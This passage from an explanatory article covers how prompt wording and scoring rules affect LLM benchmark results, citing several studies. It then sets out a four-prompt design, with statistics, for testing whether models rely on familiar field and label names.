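The largest difference was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under the usual scoring rule, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

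Under the usual rule, Gemma 2's twelve scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The largest possible standard deviation for twelve scores in that range is 0.325, which requires half of them to be at each end, and evenly spaced scores would have one of about 0.20. The scores therefore bunched near the two ends. With some templates Gemma 2 did about as well as guessing among four options, and with others it came close to its best score. This pattern looks more like an error in what the scorer reads than a gradual decline in the model's understanding of the question.

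The templates are a likely reason. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates require a set phrase, such as "The answer is [choice]." A model that follows this instruction will begin with "The", while the scorer measures the probability of an option. Four of the other templates number the options 1 to 4 instead of lettering them.

One published number can't be right. Hua and colleagues write that Gemma 2's judged accuracy still varied by 0.17 over the 12 templates. For a given range, the standard deviation is smallest when one score is at each end and the other ten are exactly in the middle:

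smallest standard deviation = √(2 × 0.085² / 12) ≈ 0.035

This is seven times the reported 0.005. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since a range of 0.017 would be normal for 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005.

They also checked whether the templates rank the models in the same order, by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. An average of 1 means the order is always the same. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

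| Benchmark | Rank agreement, usual rule | Rank agreement, judge, same models | Rank agreement, judge, all seven models | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
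| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 | 88% |

(For NarrativeQA under the usual rule, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.)

The usual rule for MATH extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. Its scores were as stable as the judge's, so a judge is not needed for stable scores if a rule can recognise all the right answers.

### How much of the variation did the judge remove?

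The judge removed more than 99% of the variance in template averages for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models on paraphrased prompts. The standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama 2 7B Chat, a drop of about 98% in variance, and from 0.039 to 0.010 for the first Mistral 7B, a drop of about 94%. On MATH there was hardly any variation to remove. The share of variation due to scoring therefore depends on how badly the original scoring rule fits the prompts.

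These shares may also reflect more than scoring errors. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual rule scored the model without having it write anything, whereas the judge read a complete written answer. Writing may change which answer a model reaches, as well as how reliably a scorer can read it. Scoring the same written answers with both a simple text-matching rule and a judge would separate these effects.

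The results for GPQA are weaker than the headline claim. The judged rank agreement of 0.90 comes from including the three commercial models, which were probably well ahead of the small open ones and so easy to rank. Among the four open models it was 0.50. With four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 means considerable reordering. But if the four had nearly equal accuracy on such hard questions, a few changed answers would be enough to cause this reordering.

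The 52% shows the sensitivity more directly. On almost half of the 50 GPQA questions, whether Gemma 2 was right depended on the template. It was not simply guessing, since a model that guessed afresh among four options would get the same result under all 12 templates only about 3% of the time. Across all six benchmarks, the share of questions with the same result under every template was 73%, so the wording decided whether the answer was correct on roughly one question in four. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal impact, which is reasonable for the averages but understates the effect on single answers.

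The study provides little evidence about neutral field names. All 12 NarrativeQA templates keep the names "Story", "Question" and "Answer", even the one that adds "Whisper your reply". The multiple-choice templates reword the instruction, but the question already makes the task clear. None of the benchmarks is an inference task, where the two input sentences alone don't show what the model should do. A model could pass this test and still lose many points when "Premise" becomes "Input 1".

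Other studies with free-form answers found larger effects, though some of them are fragile. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) phrased the same instruction as a statement, a question, an exclamation ("How important it is to solve the problem step by step!") and a command. They tested ten open models on four benchmarks, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on the AIME mathematics competition varied by 16.7 points. That year's AIME has only 30 problems, so this gap is five problems, and the models' output was partly random. Without the randomness, the largest gaps they highlight were 6.7 points, or two problems. *ReliableEval* (2025) reports substantial prompt sensitivity even in top-performing models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

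### Stable averages, unstable answers

A model's average accuracy can stay steady across prompt templates even when many of its answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how often this happens. For example, if a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one template and only the second with another, it scores 50% with both. Comparing the averages shows no sensitivity to the template, although both questions flip between right and wrong.

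For each dataset, Sadrieh compares two gaps. One is between the best and worst template averages. The other is the gap between the best and worst score on a single question, averaged over all questions:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between template averages) / (average gap on single questions)

The fraction is 0 if the same templates are best and worst for every question and 1 in the example above. It averaged 54% across four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and 11 datasets they had not trained on. It was 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for nearly every question. It was above 70% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and on ANLI, a collection of hard inference problems.

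These percentages are not shares of variance, because they come from gaps between extremes. The more templates there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them flips a borderline question, so the gap on single questions grows faster than the gap between averages. Part of the high figure for ANLI may reflect its 15 templates. (The small inference dataset CB also has 15, though, and its fraction was only 15% to 52%, so the number of templates can't be the whole explanation.)

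Another result in the thesis seems to contradict the study with the judge. Sadrieh mainly scored written answers by their word overlap with the reference. The differences between templates were smaller when Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the options instead. In small models tuned on short-answer tasks, the right option can stay the most probable while the text that the model writes changes with the template. In the ARC-Challenge test, the prompts asked for answers in a different form from the one used in the probability comparison. Probability scoring can therefore hide or exaggerate sensitivity, depending on whether it scores answers in the form that the prompt requests.

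The thesis mainly aims to train models so that their answers to individual questions change less when the prompt is reworded. The usual method is to tune a model on several templates per task, and each template produces its own adjustment to the model's parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and ordinary averaging reduced the size of the adjustments by about a fifth.

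Sadrieh therefore discards the smallest adjustments, picks the direction with the greater total weight for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments that agree with it. This roughly halved the variance on single questions for the two smallest models, though it somewhat lowered Llama's accuracy. It did not reduce variance this way on the two 8B models, where training changed only a small set of added parameters. Shuffling all the templates together gave the best accuracy on three of the four models but did not make single answers more stable.

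Adding a penalty for disagreement between paraphrases, similar to the one Sun and colleagues applied to their soft prompts, made the Llama models more consistent on the tasks used in training but not on new tasks. Consistent answers can also be wrong. With the merged training, four of six sampled difficult questions got the same answer under every template, and at least one of those four answers was wrong.

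### Changes inside the model when the answer stays the same

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for instability that no scoring of answers could reveal. They measure how strongly a model favours the right answer as

*v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability of the right answer. They then hide words of the question and options in every possible combination and see how *v* changes. For two words, the *interaction* is the part of the effect that appears only when both are visible:

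interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(only the first) − *v*(only the second) + *v*(neither)

In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, "not" and "eggs" should interact strongly, because neither word alone identifies the answer. For larger groups of words, the formula adds and subtracts the values for all their subsets.

The researchers computed these interactions for 50 open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using five templates that differ only in details such as capitals and separators. Their metric, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the average relative change in the strongest interactions from one template to another. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. An interaction that kept its sign would have to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5 to reach that value. In the cases they examined closely, 60% to 80% of the strongest interactions were unstable even when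 the model's answer did not change.

This instability doesn't harm a user who still gets the same right answer, and the method may add some instability of its own. It hides words, which produces sentences unlike those people normally write. An interaction among eight words also adds and subtracts 256 values of *v*, so if each value carries a little independent noise, the noise in the total is 16 times as large as in a single value. This could partly explain why interactions among many words were found to be the least stable.

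The comparisons between models are more useful, because the same method applies to all of them. Instruction-tuned models were almost always steadier than their base versions, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones of the same series. Models that send each input through only some of their parameters were less steady than those that use all of them. Solved examples also made models steadier, with most of the improvement coming from the first one, so small formatting choices matter most in zero-shot tests. Qin and colleagues found the same patterns when they used real paraphrases on open-ended tasks.

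### Judges also depend on their prompts

The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's verdicts when it acts as a judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. For ten of the tasks, Yagubyan also wrote a second judging prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, or about five of the 20 combinations of judge and task.

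The test was severe because the two responses were always good and close in quality. Checking an answer against a reference is much easier. On OpenbookQA, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed perfectly with the students' majority (a Cohen's kappa of 1.00, where 0 is chance agreement), and on ARC-Challenge kappa was 0.98. On NarrativeQA, where answers are free phrases, kappa was 0.67, but the students' agreement with one another was only about as high.

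Hua and colleagues checked the effect of the judge on ARC-Challenge by using GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini. Average scores hardly changed, and neither did the variation between templates for six of the seven models. The seventh was Gemini, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. They did not reword the judging prompt for a given benchmark, so their results don't show how much its wording matters.

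Neutral answer labels would make judging harder. If "foo" stands for entailment and the model describes the relation in words instead, a judge given only the two sentences, the reference "foo" and the model's reply can't tell that the answer is right. The judging prompt would have to define each label, and the judge would have to apply those definitions, which small models often ignore when they are tested.

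## How to design a test that separates task understanding from reliance on names

Comparing a prompt that uses ordinary names with one that uses neutral names shows how large the name effect is but not what causes it. When the model does understand the task, the most common cause is that the ordinary names gave information that the neutral prompt lacks. Two more prompts are enough to check for this.

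### Four prompts for the same items

The tester writes one prompt with semantic names and one with neutral names, then writes each of them again with a full task definition. Each model answers the same items under all four prompts, and one scoring rule marks every answer. For inference, the prompts could differ like this:

| | No definition | Full definition |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic names | Fields "Premise" and "Hypothesis"; options entailment, contradiction, neutral | The same, plus: Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and so on |
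| Neutral names | Fields "Input 1" and "Input 2"; options A, B, C | The same, plus: Answer "A" if Input 2 must be true whenever Input 1 is true, and so on |

The two definitions should match word for word apart from the names. The neutral prompts must not contain words like "hypothesis" or "entailment" anywhere, including in the system prompt and the required output format.

Suppose two models get the following scores. (All the numbers are invented.)

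| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic names, no definition | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Semantic names, definition | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Neutral names, no definition | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Neutral names, definition | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Name effect without a definition | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Name effect with a definition | 0.03 | 0.24 |

A study that left out the definition would find the same 27-point name effect for both models, because only the neutral prompt with a definition separates them. With a definition, model A does almost as well without the usual names as with them, so its score of 0.55 was due to missing information. Model B gained only 5 points from the same definition, which suggests that it relies on the names.

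The formula from the first section, score = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *g*, gives a rough estimate of *r*, the share of items on which a model works out the task. If both models have a skill *s* of 0.84 and guess correctly a third of the time, then with neutral names and a definition, *r* is about 94% for model A and 53% for model B. Without the definition, both models still work out the task on about 43% of the items, presumably because two sentences side by side often suggest an inference task.

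The comparison only works for models that do well with the usual names. A model that scores 0.40 on a three-way task with semantic names can lose only about 7 points before it reaches chance, so a small name effect would be weak evidence that it doesn't rely on names.

Replacing the field names and the answer labels together also does not show which of them model B depends on. Two further prompts that include the definition would show this, one replacing only the field names and the other replacing only the answer labels.

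### Controls for the loss that remains

The definition rules out lost information as the cause of model B's 24-point drop, but other explanations remain besides familiarity with the names. The model may be biased toward one of the letters, the layout may be unfamiliar, or the scorer may miss correct answers. Each explanation predicts a result that the tester can check.

| Control | Result that would weaken the case against model B |
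|---|---|
| Several neutral vocabularies | B loses many points with one vocabulary and few with the others |
| Each label stands for each class in turn | B's score depends heavily on the assignment |
| Reworded prompts with semantic names | Rewording alone changes B's score by a similar amount |
| A higher limit on output length | The loss shrinks as the limit rises |
| A second scoring rule, or reading the outputs | Many answers are right but in the wrong form |
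| People answer the neutral prompt | People do badly too |

A single neutral vocabulary isn't enough, because the result can depend on the particular names chosen. In the Blocksworld tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, the same model solved more than twice as many puzzles with one set of meaningless names as with another. Even single letters aren't completely neutral, since A is also the best school grade. Averaging over three or more vocabularies reduces the effect of any one choice of names.

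Three letters can be assigned to three classes in six ways, but three assignments are enough for each letter to stand for each class once (A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B). Counting how often the model answers with each letter across these assignments then shows whether it favours one.

Misleading names give more direct evidence than neutral ones. The tester keeps the definitions but swaps the words "entailment" and "contradiction", then estimates how often the model follows the new mapping, as in the tests with reversed labels. Model B's errors should be scattered if odd prompts merely confuse it, but should mostly fit the words' ordinary meanings if it relies on the names. The tester should state in the prompt that the words have new meanings, so that the swap doesn't look like a misprint.

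Rewording prompts while keeping their semantic names shows how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to names. If the spreads Pecher and colleagues found on multiple-choice tasks are gaps between the best and worst of ten prompts, and the scores are roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 1 point for prompts with clear instructions and 6 to 10 points for minimal prompts. The two cells without a definition will therefore usually be much noisier than the two with one, and will need more templates.

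All four prompts need the same reasoning setting and the same output length limit, which should be high enough that very few answers in any cell reach it. Reporting the average output length in each cell also shows whether a model used longer outputs to reach a good neutral score.

#### Can people solve the neutral prompt?

The case against model B assumes that the neutral prompt with a definition contains everything needed to answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar assumption for questions altered by typos, stray characters, added text and paraphrases. For each benchmark and each of the four riskiest kinds of change, such as deleting short common words, three experts judged whether 35 altered questions still had the same answer and whether a reader could still find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions in the same way and found five that the changes had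 spoiled. In some of these, the change had broken up a phrase such as "greater than".

In that procedure, people judge whether a question is answerable. For renamed tasks, it is better to have them answer the questions, because a definition can look complete and still be confusing. Participants should not know the task's usual vocabulary, since a linguist would recognise inference and supply the missing names. With 100 answers and an accuracy around 80%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether people score closer to model A's 0.81 or model B's 0.60.

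#### Choosing prompts fairly

Testers usually adjust a prompt a few times until it works, and they may do this more carefully for the ordinary prompt than for the neutral one. To avoid creating a name effect this way, they should put the same effort into all four cells and adjust the prompts on items that are not in the final test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies that test AI, recommends trying out ideas on two to five items, adjusting the prompt on a larger set, and keeping a final set unseen until the end.

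Picking the best template in each cell is also risky. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on random samples of questions, using three small open models. For Mistral 7B, a different prompt came out best in each of five samples of 200 MMLU questions. The top prompt ranks first partly by luck, so its score is likely to fall on new items.

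Comparing the best of ten semantic templates with a single neutral one can show a name effect even if names make no difference. If template scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten is on average about 7.7 points above the mean, and the comparison would count that gap as a name effect. Averaging over all the templates avoids this.

### Comparing answers item by item

Because each model answers the same items in every cell, the tester can compare its answers item by item as well as on average. Suppose the test has 500 items and, with a definition, model A gets 420 right under semantic names and 405 under neutral ones. Switching from semantic to neutral names changes 25 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, while the other 465 stay right or stay wrong. The name effect is (25 − 10) / 500, or 3 percentage points.

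Its standard error depends only on the items that changed:

standard error = √((share of items that changed − effect²) / *N*)

The standard error here is √((0.07 − 0.03²) / 500), or about 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of items would have given a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval that included zero (−1.7 to 7.7).

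Pairing helps because many items are easy or hard whatever the prompt, and this part of the variation cancels when the tester subtracts one answer from the other. For any two scores *X* and *Y* on the same item,

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

When the two sets of answers are more similar, their covariance is larger and the error is smaller. The same method works for the difference between the name effects with and without a definition. Each item then has four scores, which the tester combines into one number before averaging across items.

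Repeating each question also helps, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that repeated answers usually varied more than results varied with the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, doesn't always remove this noise, because the way a provider groups requests can still change the output.

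Model A's interval of 0.7 to 5.3 points is valid only for the pair of templates tested. Another pair might have given a different effect, and testing more items with the same pair would not show this.

### How many templates a test needs

A tester who wants a result that holds beyond one wording has to treat the templates as a sample, just like the items. If each of *P* templates contains each of *N* items, the variance of the average score is

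variance = *s*ₚ² / *P* + *s*ᵢ² / *N* + *s*ₚᵢ² / (*P* × *N*)

The first term covers differences between templates that affect all items, such as a confusing instruction. The standard deviation of these differences is *s*ₚ. The second term covers differences in difficulty between items. The third covers cases where a particular template happens to suit a particular item. If the model answers each item only once per template, the third term also includes random variation between repeated answers.

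More items reduce the last two terms but not the first. With *s*ₚ = 0.05 and one template, the standard error can't fall below 5 points, however many items there are. With ten templates, this minimum falls to 0.05 / √10, or 1.6 points. The table shows the total standard error using invented but plausible values for the other two terms, *s*ᵢ = 0.30 and *s*ₚᵢ = 0.25. Together with *s*ₚ, these values fit an accuracy of about 81%.

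| Templates | Items | Answers needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 2.1 |

With one template, using ten times as many items lowers the standard error by only 0.3 points. Collecting the same 5,000 answers across ten templates cuts it by more than half. Using too many templates with too few items is also inefficient (fourth row).

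A name effect is a difference between two averages, so the variance between templates counts twice if the tester writes the semantic and neutral templates independently. With one template on each side and a standard deviation of 5 points between templates, the standard error is at least √2 × 5, or 7.1 points. Model A's 3-point effect would then be well within the normal variation between wordings, while model B's 24-point effect would still be much larger than that variation. With ten templates on each side, the template part of the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

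Paired templates work better still. The tester writes ten templates with semantic names, then copies each one and changes only the names. Any clumsy instruction appears in both versions, so most of its effect cancels when their scores are compared. The average of the ten score differences gives the name effect, and their spread measures how much that effect depends on the wording.

To estimate *s*ₚ, the tester can run a small pilot with several templates and calculate the standard deviation of their average scores. This overstates *s*ₚ because each average also contains some of the third term. With the values above, the observed standard deviation would be 5.1 points with 500 items and 6.1 with 50, instead of 5.0.

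The same reasoning applies when a model judges the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a similar limit for judges that favour particular systems, and only adding more judges can reduce the error from this favouritism. The paper uses three runs per combination, because with a single run the tester can't tell an interaction from random noise.

### How much do templates vary in practice?

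Two studies from 2026 estimate these components and appear to disagree. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to prompt changes for most open models, while Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes 2.7% to the prompt on MMLU.

Brittlebench takes existing benchmarks and alters each question in many ways, then records whether the model gets each version right. It splits the variance of these right-or-wrong results into two parts:

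total variance = variance of the items' average scores + average variance within an item

An item adds nothing to the second part if the model gets it right in every version, and adds the maximum of 0.25 if the model gets it right in half of them. The *brittleness score* is the second part divided by the total.

On six multiple-choice benchmarks, this score was about half for most of the open Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and above 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Each model answered each version only once, so the second part includes any random variation. Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt changes.

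A brittleness score measures variation in single answers, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of a benchmark score is noise. The second part of the formula above corresponds to *s*ₚ² + *s*ₚᵢ², and most of it shrinks when the tester averages over many items. With the invented values from the table, the brittleness score would be 42%, although *s*ₚ² makes up only 1.6% of the variance of a single answer. In an average over ten templates and 500 items, *s*ₚ² accounts for 56% of the variance because the item terms have shrunk.

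The drop in accuracy also depends on the kind of change made to the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful change to the words, such as adding typos or extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. A name effect is better compared with the paraphrase figures, since a neutral prompt contains no typos.

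Messing's study uses a longer version of the formula for the variance of an average score, with terms for the model, the judge and the temperature. Its MMLU test had 200 questions, four prompt variants and three models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four variants. For four scores, a range of 1.4 points implies an *s*ₚ of roughly 0.7 points, compared with 5 points in the worked example.

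A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this variant under a rule that variants must share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, a neutral prompt without a definition is more than a rewording of the task, so a tester shouldn't include it when estimating *s*ₚ.

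Messing also shows what happens when testers ignore these components. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, one model scored the responses using a single judging prompt. The reference value was an average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence interval contained that value about as often as it should. With 2,000, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for one judge and one prompt.

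In a safety benchmark scored by models, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. A test of names that uses a model as judge should therefore probably add a second and third judge before adding templates, but a small pilot can show whether this holds for the task at hand.

### Showing the result as a range of ranks

Readers often want to know which model is better, and a ranking hides how uncertain the order is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, replace each rank with a range. They compare every pair of models on the same items with paired tests, then count how many models are clearly worse and how many are clearly better than a given one. With *M* models and rank *M* for the best,

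lowest plausible rank = 1 + number of models that are clearly worse

highest plausible rank = *M* − number of models that are clearly better

If one of 15 models clearly beats four others and clearly loses to three, its rank, counting from the worst, is between 5 and 12. Deciding which differences are clear requires a correction, because with 14 comparisons per model some will look significant by chance. Holm's method sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α / *K*, the next with α / (*K* − 1), and so on, where α is the accepted error rate. It stops at the first p-value that is too large.

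They applied this method to MMLU results for 15 models, averaging each question's results over 100 prompt templates. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the models' rank ranges overlapped so much that the observed order was meaningless. Randomly resampling the items, a common alternative, gave ranges that were too narrow when models were equally good. In simulations with such ties, those ranges contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the method based on paired tests.

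Averaging over the templates first means treating these 100 as the only ones of interest. With 100 templates, this makes little difference, since an *s*ₚ of 5 points leaves a standard error of 0.5 points, but with three or four the ranges would be too narrow.

It makes sense to calculate the ranges separately for semantic and neutral names, with a definition given in both cases. Models A and B would tie in the ranking for semantic names and be far apart in the ranking for neutral names. Neuhof and Benjamini advise publishing the scores next to the ranks, because a rank doesn't show whether two models differ by 1 point or by 21.

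### What a report should disclose

A report on a name effect should let another tester repeat the experiment and check the most likely alternative explanations. It needs at least:

- the full text of every template, including the system prompt, the neutral versions and the definitions
- the scores in all four cells for every template, along with the chance level
- the name effect with and without a definition, with paired confidence intervals that include variation between templates
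- the exact model version and provider, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the output limit
- whether anyone tuned the model on prompts in the neutral format
- the scoring rule, and the judge's prompt if a model did the scoring
- how often the model gave each answer, an invalid answer, or an answer cut off by the limit
- how people did on the neutral prompt
- which prompts the testers tried and discarded, and on which items

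NAAIMES calls for most of the technical details in this list and for full logs of the inputs and outputs. Logs are particularly useful here because another researcher can rescore the outputs under a different rule without running the model again.

Few benchmarks meet such a standard. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) graded nine cybersecurity benchmarks on 44 criteria, and most scored low on prompt robustness and statistical reliability. Its top mark for prompt diversity requires more than 50 prompts per task, while a benchmark that reports only its best prompt gets a low mark. A name test usually needs fewer. With an *s*ₚ of 5 points, going from ten templates to 50 lowers the template part of the error from 1.6 points to 0.7, and the extra answers would often be more useful if they covered more items or another neutral vocabulary.

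### Are names a legitimate part of the task?

One could object that a neutral prompt tests a situation nobody will meet, so a score of 0.60 on it is no reason to avoid model B. Someone who wants a model to sort film reviews will name the labels "positive" and "negative", not "foo" and "bar", and if those names help the model, that is an advantage. NAAIMES partly supports this objection. It advises testers to approximate real use and avoid contrived scenarios, and it warns that models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A prompt full of names like "foo" could well look like a test, although nobody seems to have measured whether neutral names have this effect.

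The score with semantic names estimates how well the model does when people ask in the usual way, while the score with neutral names and a definition estimates how well it does when it has only the definition to go on. A lower neutral-name score doesn't make the semantic-name score wrong.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same answers can be used to estimate both, but the second estimate has larger error bars, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST lets the evaluator choose between them but wants the choice stated. For prompts, the evaluator must choose which wordings are acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026),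 a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, calls this a substantive decision rather than a technical one. If only prompts with the customary names are acceptable, model B scores 0.84 and has no weakness.

But normal use also includes tasks without customary names. A company may sort complaints into categories with codes like "R7", and a researcher may define "protest" more narrowly than the dictionary does. The familiar word can then hurt performance, as it did in the codebook tests by Mishra and colleagues. Model B would be a poor choice for either job, but you couldn't tell that from its score of 0.84 with the usual names.

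The objection also fails when people use an ordinary score to support a broader claim, such as that a model can carry out any task someone explains to it. Model B's results contradict that claim, even though it sorts sentence pairs as well as model A when the prompt labels the sentences "Premise" and "Hypothesis". A tester who only wants to know about ordinary use can skip the neutral prompts, but should still use several templates with the usual names, because people word their requests differently.
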